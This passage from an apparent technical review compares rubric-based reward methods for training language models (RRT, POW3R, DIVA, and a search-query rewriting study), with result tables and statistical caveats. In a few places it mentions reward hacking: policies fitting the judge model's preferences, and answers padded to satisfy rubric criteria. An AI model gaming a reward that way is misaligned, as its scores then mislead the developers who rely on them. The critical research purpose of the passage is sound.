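a² × φ(u)² / (P(1 − P)), with u = a(z − b),

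where φ is the height of the normal curve. It adds this up over all the rollouts in the group, has the judge mark the criterion with the highest total, updates the quality estimates and chooses again. For a letter of average quality, the diagnosis criterion gives 0.64 and the urgent help criterion 0.13, so the judge would check the diagnosis first.

### What RRT gained

The main experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on four collections of rubrics, two on science and one on medicine. Each step used 32 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives the average share of rubric points that the trained models earned on new prompts.

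| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Sum of points | 73.8 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| RRT, network fixed after the start | 75.2 |
| RRT, network updated during training | 75.5 |

RRT finished 1.7 points ahead of the sum of points, even though the sum of points was the measure of success and RRT doesn't use the points. Much of the gain was on criteria that the original model usually failed, as one would expect from the example. POW3R finished 0.9 points ahead of the sum, and DIVA finished slightly behind it.

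The result comes from one training run per condition, and Yazdani and colleagues' confidence intervals cover only the variation between prompts. Another run with the same reward might have finished somewhat higher or lower. If the scores of such runs had a standard deviation of 1 point (an assumed figure), the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 1.4, and a gap of 1.7 could easily be due to chance. The advantage disappeared with two other models. On the measure that counts criteria instead of points, RRT was 0.2 points behind the sum of points with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

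RRT also produced shorter answers than training on the sum of points in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3.5-2B, training on the sum more than doubled the typical length of an answer, while RRT lengthened it by about a fifth and achieved nearly the same score. Readers would probably prefer the shorter answers, but the score doesn't take length into account.

GPT-5.5 judged the answers both during training and in the final test, so a policy that learned to match GPT-5.5's preferences would score well on both. Tyagi and colleagues used a larger model for the final test than for training, but both came from the GPT-5.4 family. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues evaluated their policies with three judges from different model families, which makes shared preferences less likely.

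With RRT, the model scored 73.9 when the judge marked only half of the criteria, chosen by information. With every criterion judged, it scored 75.2 with RRT and 73.8 with the sum of points, so judging half removed most of RRT's advantage. Judging half also reduced the number of judge requests by 49 per cent on the medical and science sets, and each training step took 24 to 29 per cent less time. When half the criteria were chosen at random, the model scored 73.2 with RRT and 71.4 with the sum of points. Much of the benefit with half the criteria therefore came from the way RRT combines verdicts, and choosing criteria by information added about 0.7 points.

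### Does discrimination matter?

There is little evidence that discrimination contributes to the method, although its name suggests that both item statistics do. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rollout's other verdicts. They scored the predictions by AUC, scaled so that guessing gets 50.

| Prediction based on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average of the other verdicts | 69.3 |
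| Text of the criterion only | 74.1 |
| RRT with equal discrimination for all criteria | 79.4 |
| RRT with a separate discrimination for each | 79.5 |

Difficulty accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Letting discrimination vary added 0.1 points and made the predictions worse on one of the four datasets, but it made the rewards a little more stable in the tests with reversed verdicts.

The training runs can't settle the question. In two of them, RRT took each criterion's difficulty directly from its observed pass rate and gave all criteria equal discrimination. These runs scored 73.9 and 73.8, no better than summing the points. The versions that used the network did better, but the network supplied both statistics, and no run combined the network's difficulties with equal discrimination.

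The network's predicted difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed ones. That is better than most attempts to predict exam statistics from text, but the tasks are very different, because the network learns from verdicts on similar rubrics and only has to predict how one model will do.

### What one shared quality rules out

RRT assumes that every criterion in a rubric measures the same quality, so a better answer is always more likely to pass each one. Many rubrics don't fit this assumption. Suppose a rubric requires the letter to fit on one page and to explain every treatment option. A longer letter is more likely to pass the second criterion and less likely to pass the first, and a single number can't represent that trade-off. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several qualities for such rubrics.

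The same assumption removes a useful warning sign. In an exam, a negative discrimination often reveals a wrong key, as in the shirt question. RRT's network can predict only positive discriminations, with a minimum of 0.05. If a criterion contained a false fact, good answers would tend to fail it, but RRT could at best give it very little influence, and the developer would see no negative value to prompt a second look.

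RRT also assumes that, once quality is known, passing one criterion gives no further information about passing another. Two criteria that both check for advice on urgent help violate this assumption, so RRT counts the same evidence twice. Yazdani and colleagues tested for this problem and found that the single quality explained 73 to 85 per cent of the association between verdicts, a good result for such a simple model. But among pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, 14 to 24 per cent were more closely related than the model allows, compared with 10 to 12 per cent expected by chance.

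Splitting criteria very finely may increase this overlap. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a guide to expert rubrics for training, argues that criteria should test the smallest *meaningful* unit, because splitting them as far as possible weakens the reward.

RRT replaces an expert's judgement of importance with a measure of evidence. A doctor might assign 80 of 100 points to the advice on urgent help because a patient could die without it, but RRT would ignore those points. It does penalise answers heavily for failing an item that nearly every answer passes, which should help with basic safety requirements. POW3R uses the expert's points as starting weights, so it is the more cautious choice when the points reflect real differences in harm.

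### Checking a rubric before training

RRT estimates quality from the rubric's own criteria, so it can't show whether the rubric rewards the right things. If most of the criteria reward padding, a padded answer will get a high quality estimate. Item-rest correlations have the same weakness when every item on a test is biased. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing the rubric's scores with a separate human judgement.

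Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, made such a comparison a condition for training. The team works at Vanguard, an investment company, and published the study in October. It trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find better documents. The rubric passed through four steps:

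1. Annotators graded about 100 rewritten questions from 0 to 2, according to whether the documents found would answer the original question, and explained their grades.
2. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: whether the rewrite keeps the user's intent, keeps names and dates, is specific, and is a clean search query.
3. They checked that a judge model using this rubric scored good rewrites above weak ones, in the order the annotators preferred, and that its scores agreed with the human grades.
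4. Only then did they use the rubric in training, combined with an automatic measure of the search results.

Like the upper-lower index, the third step checks whether strong and weak work get different scores, but it uses human judgment rather than the total score to identify strong work.

The trained models had to find a document containing the answer among the top three results:

| Method | Success in the top three |
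|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.9% |
| Trained on pass/fail reward | 68.0% |
| Trained on graded search results only | 71.9% |
| Trained on search results and rubric | 73.6–74.0% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise the gain of about 6 points over the pass/fail reward, but training with that reward gave worse results than not rewriting the question. The gain over no rewriting is 2.1 points. With 9,000 test questions, that is too large to be chance variation between questions, though each figure comes from a single training run. Two judge models that were not used in training also gave slightly higher marks to answers based on the rubric-trained model's searches.

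The researchers conclude that a finer-grained reward largely determines whether GRPO can learn, but their results suggest that what the reward measured mattered more. The graded search reward separated the rollouts in 41 per cent of groups, against 6.5 per cent for the pass/fail reward, yet the resulting model did no better than no rewriting at all. Adding the rubric raised that share only to about 44 per cent but improved the results.

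The study doesn't show that the check helped, because the researchers trained no model with a rubric that had failed or skipped it. They also don't report how well the rubric separated good rewrites from weak ones, or what result would have led them to reject it. They drew the criteria, the examples in the judge's instructions and the test of the rubric from the same set of about 100 graded examples. A rubric usually fits the examples that shaped it better than new ones, so a developer should grade a second set for the check. The experiment used general search questions, so it is only indirect evidence about financial work, the paper's stated motivation.

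### Selecting and reviewing whole tasks

POW3R, DIVA and RRT all change the reward within a task. Developers can apply the same idea to whole tasks by dropping those that the policy always passes or always fails. QUBRIC and ARISE-RL already favour tasks of medium difficulty. The arithmetic of GRPO supports this, but developers can't use it to predict how much a model will gain in an actual run.

Bansal and colleagues did use a simple form of selection, in which their system replaced any prompt whose eight rollouts all received the same reward. They applied it only to the runs with graded rewards, because they wanted the pass/fail run to show how often that reward gave no signal. The 6-point gap between the graded and pass/fail runs may therefore include a benefit from the replacements. None of the experiments on POW3R, RRT or search queries compares a run on tasks filtered by pass rate with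 an otherwise identical run on unfiltered tasks, so they don't show how large that benefit is.

These studies also don't show whether expert review of tasks leads to better models, which is what matters most to anyone paying for it. None of them trains one model on reviewed tasks and another on the same tasks before review. Zhang's comparison of original and stricter tests for Python problems came closest, and it found almost no difference on new problems. But besides adding tests, a reviewer would rewrite unclear instructions, correct wrong answers and throw some tasks away.

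A direct comparison would start with two copies of a set of unreviewed tasks. Experts would review one copy, and the developer would train several models on each. Graders would then score the models' answers to new tasks without knowing which model wrote which answer. If the scores of repeated runs again had a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer would need about six runs on each side to detect a true difference of 1.7 points four times out of five. The developer should also decide in advance what to do about the tasks that reviewers reject. Leaving them out makes the reviewed set smaller, and replacing them means the two sets no longer contain the same tasks.
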